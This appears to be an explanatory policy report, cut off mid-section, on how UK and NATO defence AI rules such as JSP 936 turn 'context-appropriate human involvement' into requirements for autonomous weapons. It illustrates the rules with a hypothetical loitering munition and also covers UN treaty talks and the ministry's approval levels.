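# Context-appropriate human involvement: how UK and NATO defence AI policy turns human judgment into requirements

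## The rules on human involvement in military AI, and who makes them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for targets, recommend which ones to attack and, in some weapons, carry out the attack. Governments that buy these systems have had to state what part people must keep in the process. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The US Department of Defense requires an appropriate level of human judgment over the use of force. In 2021, the members of NATO, including both countries, adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. These statements are short and general, and somebody has to turn them into test plans, contract terms and operating limits before they affect any weapon.

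Military AI systems vary in how much they involve humans. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. The paper also describes a US strike on a school during the Iran war, in which an algorithm reportedly identified the target, the data were allegedly out of date, and the people overseeing the process failed to catch the error. Human oversight alone therefore does not guarantee that errors are caught. The UK government's Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030.

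### Where AI can act in an attack

An attack has five steps: finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding whether to attack it, striking it, and assessing the damage. AI can take on work at every step.

Armed forces use AI in the search for targets mostly to steer vehicles and monitor their sensors. Uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats carry cameras, radar or sonar, and some navigate for themselves. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) gives the example of the Ghost, a miniature helicopter then on trial in the UK, which can fly itself and track targets by analysing images. Identification means classifying what the sensors pick up, for example as a tank, a tractor or a decoy. The US military's Project Maven applies AI to photographs and video, and the UK has a similar project for satellite images. Software can also support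 decisions by ranking targets, suggesting courses of action and proposing which unit should deal with which target.

Weapons that automate the strike itself predate the current wave of AI. For more than 20 years, militaries have had systems that detect incoming missiles or aircraft and respond faster than a person could. One example is Phalanx, an air-defence gun that the UK operates. The Dual Mode Brimstone, a British missile, can identify, track and hit vehicles inside a search area set before launch. Image analysis can compare the scene before and after a strike to help people judge whether to attack again.

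With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person approves the action; with a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A decision-support tool is software that gives people information or recommendations and leaves the action to them. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology points out that a tool that helps to pick targets raises many of the same ethical issues as a system that also fires.

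### A hypothetical munition

Suppose a British project team is developing a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. Its software recognises armoured vehicles. Its operators mark out a search area of 5 km by 5 km, and it can search for up to 40 minutes.

The munition has two modes. In mode A, it reports each vehicle it recognises and waits for an operator to approve or refuse the attack, so a human is in the loop. In mode B, it attacks without further approval, within limits that people set before launch. Mode B keeps a human on the loop only if the radio link lets the operator see what the munition is doing in time to stop it. An enemy may jam that link or use it to locate the sender, which is a large part of the reason for wanting mode B.

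Much can change across 25 square kilometres in forty minutes. A car at 40 km/h crosses the search area in seven and a half minutes, so people whom nobody saw at launch may be beside the target when the munition dives. Enemark, a professor of international relations, raises this objection to a real weapon, the Israeli-made Harpy, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee. The Harpy flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source, with no need for a link to an operator. Its designers limited how long and how far it can fly, but Enemark argues that it may still fail to detect changes that matter morally, such as people approaching the radar. The hypothetical munition has the same problem, and it also relies on a vehicle's appearance, which is a less reliable signature than a radar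 signal.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The munition in mode B is an autonomous weapon by the broad definition. Since 2012 the US government has used the term for a system that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Enemark notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, adopted a similar definition in 2021. This broad definition covers existing weapons: the Harpy, Phalanx when its crew sets it to fire automatically, and arguably a Brimstone searching its assigned area.

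The UK has set a higher threshold for calling a system autonomous. Enemark quotes an earlier British description of an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction", and concludes that it would seem to cover only weapons under the overall control of some highly sophisticated future AI. A government using this definition can promise never to build autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it already has.

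The UK Ministry of Defence's newer description, in its AI directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, drops the word "understanding". It describes an autonomous system as one that acts on high-level goals from human operators, perceives its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control", although oversight may still be present. An automated system, by contrast, performs only pre-programmed actions. Phalanx fits fairly well in the automated category, but Mode B could be classed as either. The munition picks which vehicle to hit, and nobody can say before launch which one that will be, which suggests autonomy. However, it arguably runs a single fixed routine of searching, matching and diving, with no real alternatives to choose from.

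Part of the difficulty is that autonomy comes in degrees, and the same aircraft can operate with more or less of it on different days. The ministry has a five-level scale, which UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) reproduces. The scale runs from "human operated", through levels at which the system assists an operator or carries out set tasks, to "highly autonomous", where the system makes independent decisions within goals that humans define.

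*Aspiration vs reality* summarises the findings of the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, which in December 2023 pressed the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. The committee proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, after somebody switches it on, it can identify a target, choose it and use lethal force against it with no more input from an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would make some of these decisions for itself, to a degree that could vary from one weapon to another. The committee argued that without a definition the UK could neither make meaningful policy nor take a full part in international talks.

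Ministers refused to adopt an official definition, and the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) gives two reasons. People in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty ban, and the government feared that such a ban would constrain the UK while its adversaries carried on. It also objected to the proposed wording, which was based on what a system could do in one part of its life, regardless of the controls people placed on it.

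That second objection has some force. Under the committee's wording, the hypothetical munition is fully autonomous even if its users only ever fly it in mode A, because it *can* attack unaided. But Enemark argues that human control means less if an operator can hand over the decision to fire by flicking a switch, since someone under pressure can so easily give it away. A definition based only on how people use a weapon doesn't account for that temptation.

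The 2022 policy statement says that the UK has no "fully autonomous" weapon systems and does not intend to develop any. The phrase there refers to weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts limits set in advance as one possible form of involvement, so mode B could be fully autonomous under the Lords committee's definition but not covered by the ministry's pledge. Anyone who applies the committee's definition to the pledge will think it rules out more than it does.

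The label "autonomous weapon" makes less difference to a British project team than one might expect from the argument over it, because the UK formula applies to any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, and JSP 936 applies to AI at every level of autonomy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says the term's meaning is still in dispute in the United States, where the category determines which approvals a weapon needs.

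### The law of armed conflict and the policy documents

The law of armed conflict governs the attack, whatever the label. Attackers must direct attacks only at military targets (distinction), and must hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage (proportionality). They must also do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break these rules (precautions). The ministry's 2022 list of core principles includes distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality. It omits precautions, but Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions still requires the UK to take them. Mode B makes this duty especially hard to meet, because there may be nobody able to call the attack off.

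No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without opening negotiations, after Russia rejected the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle the instrument's legal status.

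The rules written specifically for military AI are therefore policy. The US formula stands in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued on 25 January 2023; The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, quotes it in a comparison of allied rules. Set beside the British and NATO documents, it looks like this:

| Document | Its words on the human part | Kind of rule | Whom it binds |
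|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (UK, 2022) | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Policy statement | The Ministry of Defence, including the armed forces |
| JSP 936, Part 1 (UK, 2024) | "meaningful human control", exercised through the involvement above | Internal directive | All ministry staff |
| Principles of Responsible Use (NATO, 2021) | Six principles for AI in defence | Political agreement among allies | Allied governments, as a political commitment |
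| Directive 3000.09 (US, reissued 2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Departmental directive | The Department of Defense, including the armed forces |

None of the four is a statute, so the bodies that wrote them can rewrite them. A British official who ignores JSP 936 disobeys the ministry, which can affect the project and the official's career, but does not break an Act of Parliament. No ministry can waive the law of armed conflict, however.

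JSP 936 contains most of the practical rules on the British side, and the UK Ministry of Defence calls Part 1 its "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a rulebook that applies across the army, navy, air force and civilian ministry. In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, while "should" marks good practice that people ought to consider and apply as far as they can in the circumstances. For example, a team *must* apply the directive from the outset if a new project's requirements lead to the use of AI, but *should* bring older AI still in service into alignment so far as possible.

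The directive covers every phase of a system's life from first concept to disposal, and the ministry lists researchers, buyers, delivery teams, trials units, policymakers and users among those it most concerns. Its scope includes decision-support software and object-recognition software for surveillance images, so the same directive would apply to a tool that only recommends targets as to a munition. Private companies do not work under ministry orders, so the ministry has to apply the directive to them through contracts.

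Even requirements that use the word "must" allow some flexibility. The UK Ministry of Defence recognises that some AI applications may be unable to meet some requirements, and lets teams adapt the directive, which it calls tailoring, if they assess and manage the added risk. A cover note describes the publication as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development in November 2024. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

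Part 2 of JSP 936 is meant to help teams carry out these orders, but outsiders cannot read it. *Supporting Resources* is a web page for project teams that accompanies a tool made with the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It describes Part 2 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit and directs readers who want it to their contacts in the ministry or the laboratory.

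## What the UK formula requires and what it leaves open

The British formula is two sentences in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The UK Ministry of Defence first insists on context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It then gives two forms this involvement could take. One is "some form of real-time human supervision", in which a person approves each attack, or at least watches and can step in. The other is control through the system's operational parameters, the limits that people set beforehand on where, when and against what it may act. The ministry does not rank the two or explain when each is sufficient, and the word "could" leaves room for other forms.

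An annex on lethal autonomous weapons states the same policy as a prohibition. In it, the ministry opposes building or using any weapon without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" from first design to disposal. This is stricter than the main text because it rules out a token human role and requires involvement throughout the system's life. The ministry's legal reason is that nobody could satisfy the basic principles of the law of armed conflict while using a weapon without such involvement. If so, the formula restates a duty British forces already have.

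Another annex sets out five ethical principles, and the one on responsibility is directly relevant to weapons. It requires an explanation of how people control the system and the limits of that control. The level of control may vary, but the ministry calls the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes "essential". Duty holders, who manage activities that could put lives at risk, should not accept a system unless they are satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches the risks.

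These passages forbid any weapon whose results nobody can exercise judgement over, and any deployment for which no specific person is accountable. But the ministry explicitly keeps open the option of putting AI in weapons. It does not limit how long a weapon may run unsupervised, or distinguish between weapons that attack vehicles and weapons that attack people.

### Why the ministry refused a fixed rule

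The UK Ministry of Defence decided against requiring a human in the loop for every attack because it thinks people can control a weapon rigorously without watching it in real time, and because constant supervision may unnecessarily limit performance. Its example is a ship under attack by hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. At that speed a missile covers 30 km in under 18 seconds, and the ship may need a defensive system that detects and fires faster than any person could react.

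The example shows that requiring human approval for every shot would be a bad universal rule, but the ministry could still have made approval the norm and written an exception for missile defence. In missile defence, the crew has no time to think, and hardly anything civilian looks like a hypersonic missile. On land, software can mistake a tractor for a tank, but there is usually time for a person to check.

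Its broader answer is that limits imposed early in a technology's development would be arbitrary and constraining, and would soon go out of date. In 2024 ministers gave more weight to how much circumstances vary. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) lists what should shape the type and timing of human involvement: the purpose of the system, its physical and digital surroundings, the threats, the risks in its behaviour and the regulations that apply. Fighting at sea or high-speed air defence might warrant more autonomy than operations in a crowded city.

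In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish describe several obstacles to supervision besides speed. An enemy or the weather may cut communications, a team may have more systems than it can watch, or a system may produce more information than people can take in. Boardman and McNeish work at the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), but they stress that their paper is not ministry policy. For the hypothetical munition, the relevant obstacle is jamming.

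A better argument against the fixed rule than the hypersonic missile is that people can obey the rule without controlling anything. Boardman and McNeish describe "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and lacks the time, understanding or power to change what happens. That person may still take the blame, as a "moral crumple zone". For example, an operator with four seconds and a blurred picture is in the loop, but nobody can learn much about the target from the operator's approval.

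### Control as the end, involvement as the means

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 statement switches between "involvement" and "control" without explaining how they relate. JSP 936 connects them by basing the ministry's policy on meaningful human control, which people exercise *through* context-appropriate involvement. A footnote to a paragraph on levels of autonomy requires that such involvement always be present throughout the life of the AI, and that it achieve meaningful human control over "the operation and effects" of the autonomous system.

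A policy that required only human involvement would exclude no weapon, since every weapon is at least built by engineers and bought by officials. The footnote prevents this by counting design-stage decisions only so far as they help people control what the weapon does. However, JSP 936 does not define meaningful human control, so teams have to work out for themselves when they have reached it.

The ministry has also declined to list which systems comply. It says a list is impossible because compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that there may be no responsible way to deliver some concepts, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team following the directive could deliver a given concept safely and ethically, if necessary by changing the system or how people use it.

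So the ministry can't be expected to give a yes-or-no answer on whether it permits loitering munitions that attack on their own. Two teams could build the same aircraft and only one comply, because it tested its software among tractors and lorries while the other team tested in an empty desert.

The ministry instead requires an account, for every agreed context of use, of where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible for the system. If the context changes, the team must examine the controls again. If a system has more than one mode, the team must analyse how each mode affects people. An account of the munition's mode A in open country therefore does not cover mode B or use in a town.

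Under the directive, a team must not adopt AI if it cannot gather good enough evidence about how the AI will behave and the resulting risk is too great. If a system already in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, the people in charge must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

### Involvement across a weapon's life

"Involvement" covers more people than the operator. The UK Government defines it as the many points at which authorised and suitably qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit an AI-enabled system and its effects. Some come before use, such as testing and operator training. Others come during use, such as setting parameters and monitoring performance, or afterwards, in reports and investigations.

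Boardman and McNeish map these points in more detail, drawing on four years of work by a NATO research group. Law, policy and the culture of the organisation influence every stage. Applied to the munition, their stages run roughly as follows:

- In design and development, engineers decide what the operator will be able to see and change, for example whether the software accepts a no-attack zone around a village.
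- In testing, evaluators check whether the people using the munition really have control of it in the full range of intended uses, as well as whether it hits tanks.
- In training and mission planning, operators learn where the recognition software goes wrong, and commanders choose the search area and time limit for the particular day.
- In the mission itself, an operator approves attacks (mode A), or the limits chosen earlier do their work (mode B).
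- In the debrief, the unit compares what the munition did with what people intended, and reports any loss of control so that somebody can fix the design or the procedures.

The cycle then starts again, sometimes urgently, because new software or a new theatre of war can undo the control people had before. Control can also be lost when several systems work together, even if people control each one separately. Boardman and McNeish say both problems need more research.

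They cite Umbrello's argument that control through design is more stringent than control in use, because an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system is behaving as it does. That is a fair point about operators, but designers may understand the software well and still know nothing about who will be standing beside the target two years later.

The Dstl paper also gives a working description of control, which JSP 936 lacks. People have control when they can make informed choices in time to influence the system and so bring about effects they want or prevent effects they do not want. An earlier NATO team had divided this ability into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. The table compares the munition's two modes on these dimensions, assuming that the radio link is down in mode B.

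| What people need | Mode A: an operator approves each attack | Mode B: limits set before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Approve, refuse or wait | Whether to launch, and with what limits; nothing afterwards |
| Ability to affect the system | A refusal stops the attack | Only through the area, the time and the permitted targets |
| Time to decide | As long as the munition can keep the vehicle in view | As long as planning allows |
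| Understanding of the situation | A current picture of the vehicle and its surroundings | A forecast of the next 40 minutes |
| Understanding of the system | How far to trust this identification | How often the software errs across everything it may meet |
| Ability to predict behaviour | One dive at one known vehicle | The kind of vehicle it will attack, but not which one |

The NATO group then drafted sample requirements for each dimension. One, which fits mode B exactly, requires the system to give trained people the information they need for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the likely future situation in which it will act unsupervised. The square brackets are in the original. Most of the difficulty lies in replacing the bracketed words with something testers can measure, which each project has to do.

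### The two modes against the text

Mode A could fail to meet the policy even though an operator supervises it in real time, because the UK Ministry of Defence considers how a system does its work. If the operator cannot tell a tank from a bus on the screen, or is responsible for six munitions at once, the approval is nominal and the munition is in effect selecting the target.

In mode B, people set limits in advance, which is the other form of involvement the ministry accepts. The 2022 text does not confine this form to ships or to defence. But Boardman and McNeish point out that advance control is meaningful only if it allows for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies that may arise. The people who set the limits have to anticipate everything an operator in mode A might have noticed and stopped for.

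How hard that is depends heavily on how long the munition may search. Suppose houses line one edge of the search area and a surveillance drone has filmed the whole area just before launch. Someone who walks out of the houses after launch at 5 km/h covers about 400 metres in five minutes, so a no-attack strip 400 metres deep keeps the munition away from them during a five-minute search. For a forty-minute search the strip would have to be 3.3 km deep, which would take up two-thirds of the search area. A car at 40 km/h covers 3.3 km in five minutes, so if civilians are driving nearby, even the short search needs another safeguard, such as closed roads or a second aircraft keeping watch.

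The same munition with the same software could therefore satisfy the formula for five minutes and fail it for forty. Read together, the two ministry documents give mode B several ways to fail:

- The people who set the limits cannot predict what the munition will find inside them well enough to judge whether an attack would be lawful.
- The mission falls outside the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which tests have shown the software to work acceptably.
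- Conditions change during the flight and nobody finds out. JSP 936 requires people to monitor the environment at a rate that suits the context, and with the link down some other sensor, or a check on board, has to do that job.
- The munition behaves unsafely when it meets something unexpected, for instance by diving at its best guess when nothing matches well.
- No identified person answers for the limits, or the duty holder has signed without believing that they can control the risk.

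Mode B could probably pass if it were used against a column of tanks in open country, with no civilians for miles. It is hard to see how it could pass in a forty-minute search over a town. Jamming gives a commander a reason to want mode B there, but it doesn't help anyone predict more accurately what will be in the streets.

### The objection that the formula is too vague

Reaching that verdict required several assumptions that appear in neither document, which is roughly what critics complain about. Three months after the 2022 statement, the ministry was asked in Parliament how it would elaborate the formula so that officers had guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. Goldie (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons*, answered for the ministry that officials were exploring how to put the policy into practice and would elaborate the concept further. She also said that serving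 military lawyers conduct legal reviews of new weapons, and that their findings feed into the instructions for using each system.

In December 2023, the Lords committee concluded that context-appropriate human control is difficult to define, in a passage reprinted in the UK Government's reply. Setting a minimum level of involvement would require weighing the system's complexity and transparency, the operator's training, and when, where and for how long the weapon is deployed. Boardman and McNeish report that the researcher Kwik and several states at the UN similarly worry that even "meaningful human control" is too ambiguous to work well as a tool for making policy or law.

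The committee wanted the government to embed human control at every stage of a weapon's life, above all in selecting and attacking targets, but did not ask for one fixed method. It also wanted human accountability to be clear at all times and operators to have enough training to override the system with confidence. It asked ministers to show Parliament that they had an effective process for legal review, with thresholds that would trigger a new review when a weapon learns and changes its behaviour. It also asked for more openness about the ministry's AI ethics panel and for the panel's remit to be widened to include autonomous weapons.

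The government agreed with most of these aims but set no minimum. It mainly replied that controls will vary with the weapon and its use, while the requirement of lawful and ethical effect is "immutable". It agreed about training, but said an operator does not need a software engineer's knowledge. It expected to repeat a legal review if an update materially changed a weapon, but did not say what counts as material. It conceded that it had more to do on openness and promised to publish the panel's minutes. The panel had taken no part in making the 2022 policy on lethal autonomous weapons, but the government now held that the subject already fell within the panel's terms of reference.

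The appeal to lawful effect does not answer the objection. British forces had to obey the law of armed conflict before the formula existed, so if the formula means only that, it adds nothing. The reply also doesn't address the committee's specific focus on selecting and attacking targets. The government spread human involvement across the whole life cycle, and a reader could suspect that extensive involvement during design might make up for very little on the battlefield. The JSP 936 footnote, published nine months later, partly addresses this by requiring the involvement to achieve control over the weapon's effects.

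The formula is weak as a ban because any developer can point to some limit that a person set, and the published texts do not specify how strict that limit must be. It works better as a requirement that teams justify their choices. A team has to write down who controls what, and in which conditions, and a reviewer can find that the account is false or that the tests do not support it. How much this restrains anyone depends on the reviewers, and outsiders have few ways to observe their work.

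The ministry could narrow the gap without adopting a fixed rule. JSP 936 mentions a collection of good-practice case studies that staff can already use. Publishing one example of a design the ministry rejected, with the reasons, would answer the critics better than another statement of principle.

### The UK position in the UN talks

Abroad, the UK Government also argues that existing law already covers these weapons. It told the Lords committee that the law of armed conflict is an effective and proven framework for new weapons, whatever their technology. The committee had called for swift agreement on an international instrument prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with that law. The government preferred to build agreement on how the law applies and on good practice. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles on preventing autonomous weapons that by their nature could never comply with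 the law of armed conflict. In May it joined 51 other states in a statement supporting human involvement throughout a weapon's life.

The UK also joined the consensus later that year on a new task for the expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

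By September 2025, 42 states thought the draft elements were ready for formal negotiations, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members but not the UK. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on weapon reviews, contrasts the UK's silence with a statement it helped to lead in New York in May 2025. That statement praised the Geneva convention as the best place for progress, and Article 36 thinks its real purpose was to stop states from taking up the subject elsewhere.

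Explaining why British ministers preferred Geneva, Doughty (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons*, argued that the conclusions of the convention's expert group will have the most meaningful impact because the group works by consensus. The argument has some merit, because a treaty would not restrain the main military powers if they did not join it. In a working paper the same month, the United Kingdom (2025) praised the group's draft as the best basis for further work but did not say that the outcome should be binding. Asked in October 2026 how the UK was cooperating with other countries to regulate military AI, Kumaran (2026), in *Armed Conflict*, listed a UN resolution, a series of international conferences on responsible use and work with NATO, but did not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons.

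The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to the UN transcript. Løvold describes the report as heavily watered down. The convention's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

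Løvold, who followed the meeting, reports that the text began the week as a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody could fully explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 am on the last night, the draft still included a promise to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions", but by about 3:30 am both that phrase and the word "negotiate" were gone.

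The states gave themselves two years to develop the instrument, whose content and legal status are both undecided. The Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, but critics called it empty. Farge and Løvold do not report which side the UK took in the final bargaining.

The outcome counts against Doughty's argument for consensus. Any one of the convention's 128 member states can block progress, as Russia had just done. Farge reports that some observers and former military officers now think states should consider moving the talks outside the convention, which British diplomats were resisting in 2025. A treaty rule that settles the legality of mode B is therefore unlikely before 2028, and the project team will have to justify mode B under the general law of armed conflict and the ministry's own policy.

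## Rating a project's ethical risk and finding who must approve it

Before anyone writes recognition software, a team that wants mode B has to decide whether JSP 936 applies, find the senior officer responsible for AI in its organisation and assess the project's ethical risk. The resulting rating determines who can approve the project, from a manager inside the army to a government minister.

### Which software is in scope

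The UK Ministry of Defence describes AI as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, but does not set an exact boundary. It mainly means software developed or bought to meet a specific defence need. Paragraph 11 gives examples on both sides of the boundary, though the ministry calls them non-definitive.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Software that detects, recognises or identifies objects for surveillance | Openly available search engines |
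| Reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, in command systems and autonomous systems | Predictive text on commercial messaging services |
| Large language models in human resources applications | Common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot, if the resulting material carries low risk |
| Decision-support tools, for example for logistics or mission tactics | |

The directive clearly covers the munition. Copilot is harder to classify, because its exemption depends on how people use its output. An officer who uses it to draft a lunch invitation is exempt, but one who uses it to summarise the munition's test results for the risk assessment probably isn't, since a mistake could lower the rating. The ministry may not notice when staff use Copilot for work the directive covers. According to Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, it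 leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information.

### The Responsible AI Senior Officer

Each Top Level Budget organisation (TLB), a main part of the ministry with its own budget, must appoint a RAISO. Every project that develops or uses AI must identify its RAISO, and the project's senior owner must tell the RAISO if the risk is "medium or high". The ministry's five-level approval scale uses neither word, so a cautious team would report anything above the lowest level.

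RAISOs must ensure that their organisation's AI projects have suitable assurance and that people with defined responsibilities and the right skills do the work. They must also ensure that teams identify and manage the risks of trading ethics against military effectiveness. For example, if the munition attacks only when its software assigns a target a high confidence score, it will hit fewer tractors but also miss more tanks.

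The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the RAISOs' annual statements, lists 17 organisations that have a RAISO, from the army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. It also states that RAISOs do not develop, test or certify systems, so a RAISO's support for the munition is not evidence that its software works.

The munition would probably have two RAISOs in turn, one at Defence Equipment and Support, which buys equipment for the forces, and one in the army. At the handover, the first must ensure that the army has proper lines of accountability, and the second must understand and accept the risk of using the weapon. Large projects, and those with significant ethical risk, should also have an ethics manager and an independent check on the ethics work. The ethics manager can hold another job, such as safety manager, if they are competent and independent enough.

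### The ethical risk assessment

The team must assess ethical risk at the outset, against the ministry's five principles and the harms the system might cause. For the munition, the principles lead to questions like these:

- **Human-centricity:** Whom could each mode affect, including residents, British troops and the people in the target vehicle? Do the benefits outweigh the harm beyond the intended military effect?
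- **Responsibility:** Who answers for each thing that shapes the outcome, such as the correctness of the training images?
- **Understanding:** What do operators and commanders each need to know? The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by the software, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** Are the training data skewed? If they show tanks in fields and lorries on roads, the software may take a lorry in a field for a tank.
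- **Reliability:** How well must the software perform in the stated conditions, and which limits on area, time or function contain its errors?

*The UK's AI Principles*, a web guide for project teams, recommends first checking the ministry's library of AI projects, which records the ethical concerns earlier teams faced and the mitigations they chose. The library should save time, but a safeguard that was adequate for a surveillance drone may be far too weak for a weapon. Teams can then turn to a five-question primer in Part 2 of JSP 936.

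The ministry also requires a culture in which people of any rank feel safe to raise problems and take part in the assessment. This matters because a corporal may well be the one who has seen the software make an error, such as mistaking a combine harvester for a tank.

The team must repeat the assessment when a material change to the project's scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed. Adding mode B to a munition approved only for mode A would require a new assessment. Changes that nobody on the team made are easier to miss. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that a model's accuracy can drift as adversaries adapt, so a system that tested well may fail six months into use. If an enemy starts disguising tanks as lorries, the assessment is out of date even though the munition is the same.

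### Ratings and approval levels

The UK Ministry of Defence requires an overall risk rating for each use of AI, which combines a risk's impact with its likelihood. The rating should reflect residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and working as intended. Who approves the project should not depend on inherent risk (the risk without safeguards) or target risk (the level an organisation is aiming for).

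The scale has five ratings but only three levels of approval:

| Rating | Approval under JSP 936 | What has changed since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception | The last holder of the post has left, and no published document names who took over these approvals |
| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example through the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee | The ministry's governance page lists only the Investment Approvals Committee |
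| Moderate or minor | Oversight by the TLB, which may delegate to its own business processes | Budgets now go to new, larger areas of the ministry |

The most important boundaries are between severe and major, where the decision moves from the top of the department to a committee, and between major and moderate, where it moves into the organisation that wants the weapon. Projects rated major or above should also have a record of why AI is a better choice than existing technology.

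That comparison can favour the munition. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that panel members wanted more attention to the ethical risks of *not* using AI. If the army would otherwise shell the same ground, the munition might well kill fewer civilians. But if the army would otherwise hold its fire, the munition adds to the danger, so the team has to be honest about what the army would do without it.

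A high ethical risk rating can mean that a committee or a minister must approve a project, even if the project is too cheap to need their approval otherwise. Part 1 does not include the criteria that separate one rating from the next, so outsiders who learn that a project is rated "moderate" cannot check whether that rating is right.

The changes in the last column come from a reorganisation called defence reform. Markson (2025) reports in *MoD second perm sec departs as department 'streamlines' leadership* that the Second Permanent Secretary, Paul Lincoln, left just before it took effect, and that four directors general now report to the permanent secretary. No second permanent secretary was among the ministry's leaders who signed a joint letter in June 2026, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). The permanent secretary seems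 the natural person to take over the top approvals, but project teams shouldn't have to guess who gives them.

The Investment Approvals Committee still exists. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Our governance*, the permanent secretary formally chairs it but normally delegates the role to the Director General Finance, and the committee handles most of its business in writing. Its main job is to decide on large investments, so it will need good technical advice if it is also to judge whether software can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

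The meaning of TLB approval is also less clear now. techUK's *2025 the year in defence* (2025) describes a new structure under four leaders: the permanent secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff, the Chief of Defence Nuclear and the National Armaments Director. According to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 1st April 2025* (2025), each area receives its own multi-year budget under the reforms. The army may still be able to approve a moderate-risk project by itself, but JSP 936 was written for the old structure and doesn't specify whether it can.

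### The special referral for weapons

The ministry gives special attention to AI used in kinetic effects, meaning physical force such as an explosion, and to AI used in novel and contentious applications. The munition belongs to the first kind, and mode B arguably belongs to both.

Teams must refer "special attention applications and any AI-enabled projects and programmes" to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". They must also notify the Defence AI Centre, which gives technical guidance. The referral rule is ambiguous. If the risk condition applies to both categories, a weapon with a modest rating need not be referred. If it applies only to "any AI-enabled projects and programmes", every AI weapon must be referred.

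The second reading makes more sense. Under the first, weapons would face the same test as every other project, so there would be no reason to single them out. But a team in a hurry could defend the first reading, and a lower rating would then let it avoid both the referral and the more senior approval. The Ministry of Defence does not resolve this in its 2025 report, which says only that novel, higher-risk or contentious uses "may" need consideration or sign-off at very senior levels, including by ministers.

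### Rating the munition in each mode

The criteria are not public, so any rating of the munition involves some guesswork. Suppose both modes would be rated severe without safeguards, because a mistaken attack could kill several civilians.

In mode A, the operator is the main safeguard. If the operator understands the situation and has enough time, few mistaken attacks will go ahead, and the team might reasonably claim a rating of moderate. The army could then approve the munition itself. If the operator's approval is only nominal, the rating should go back up.

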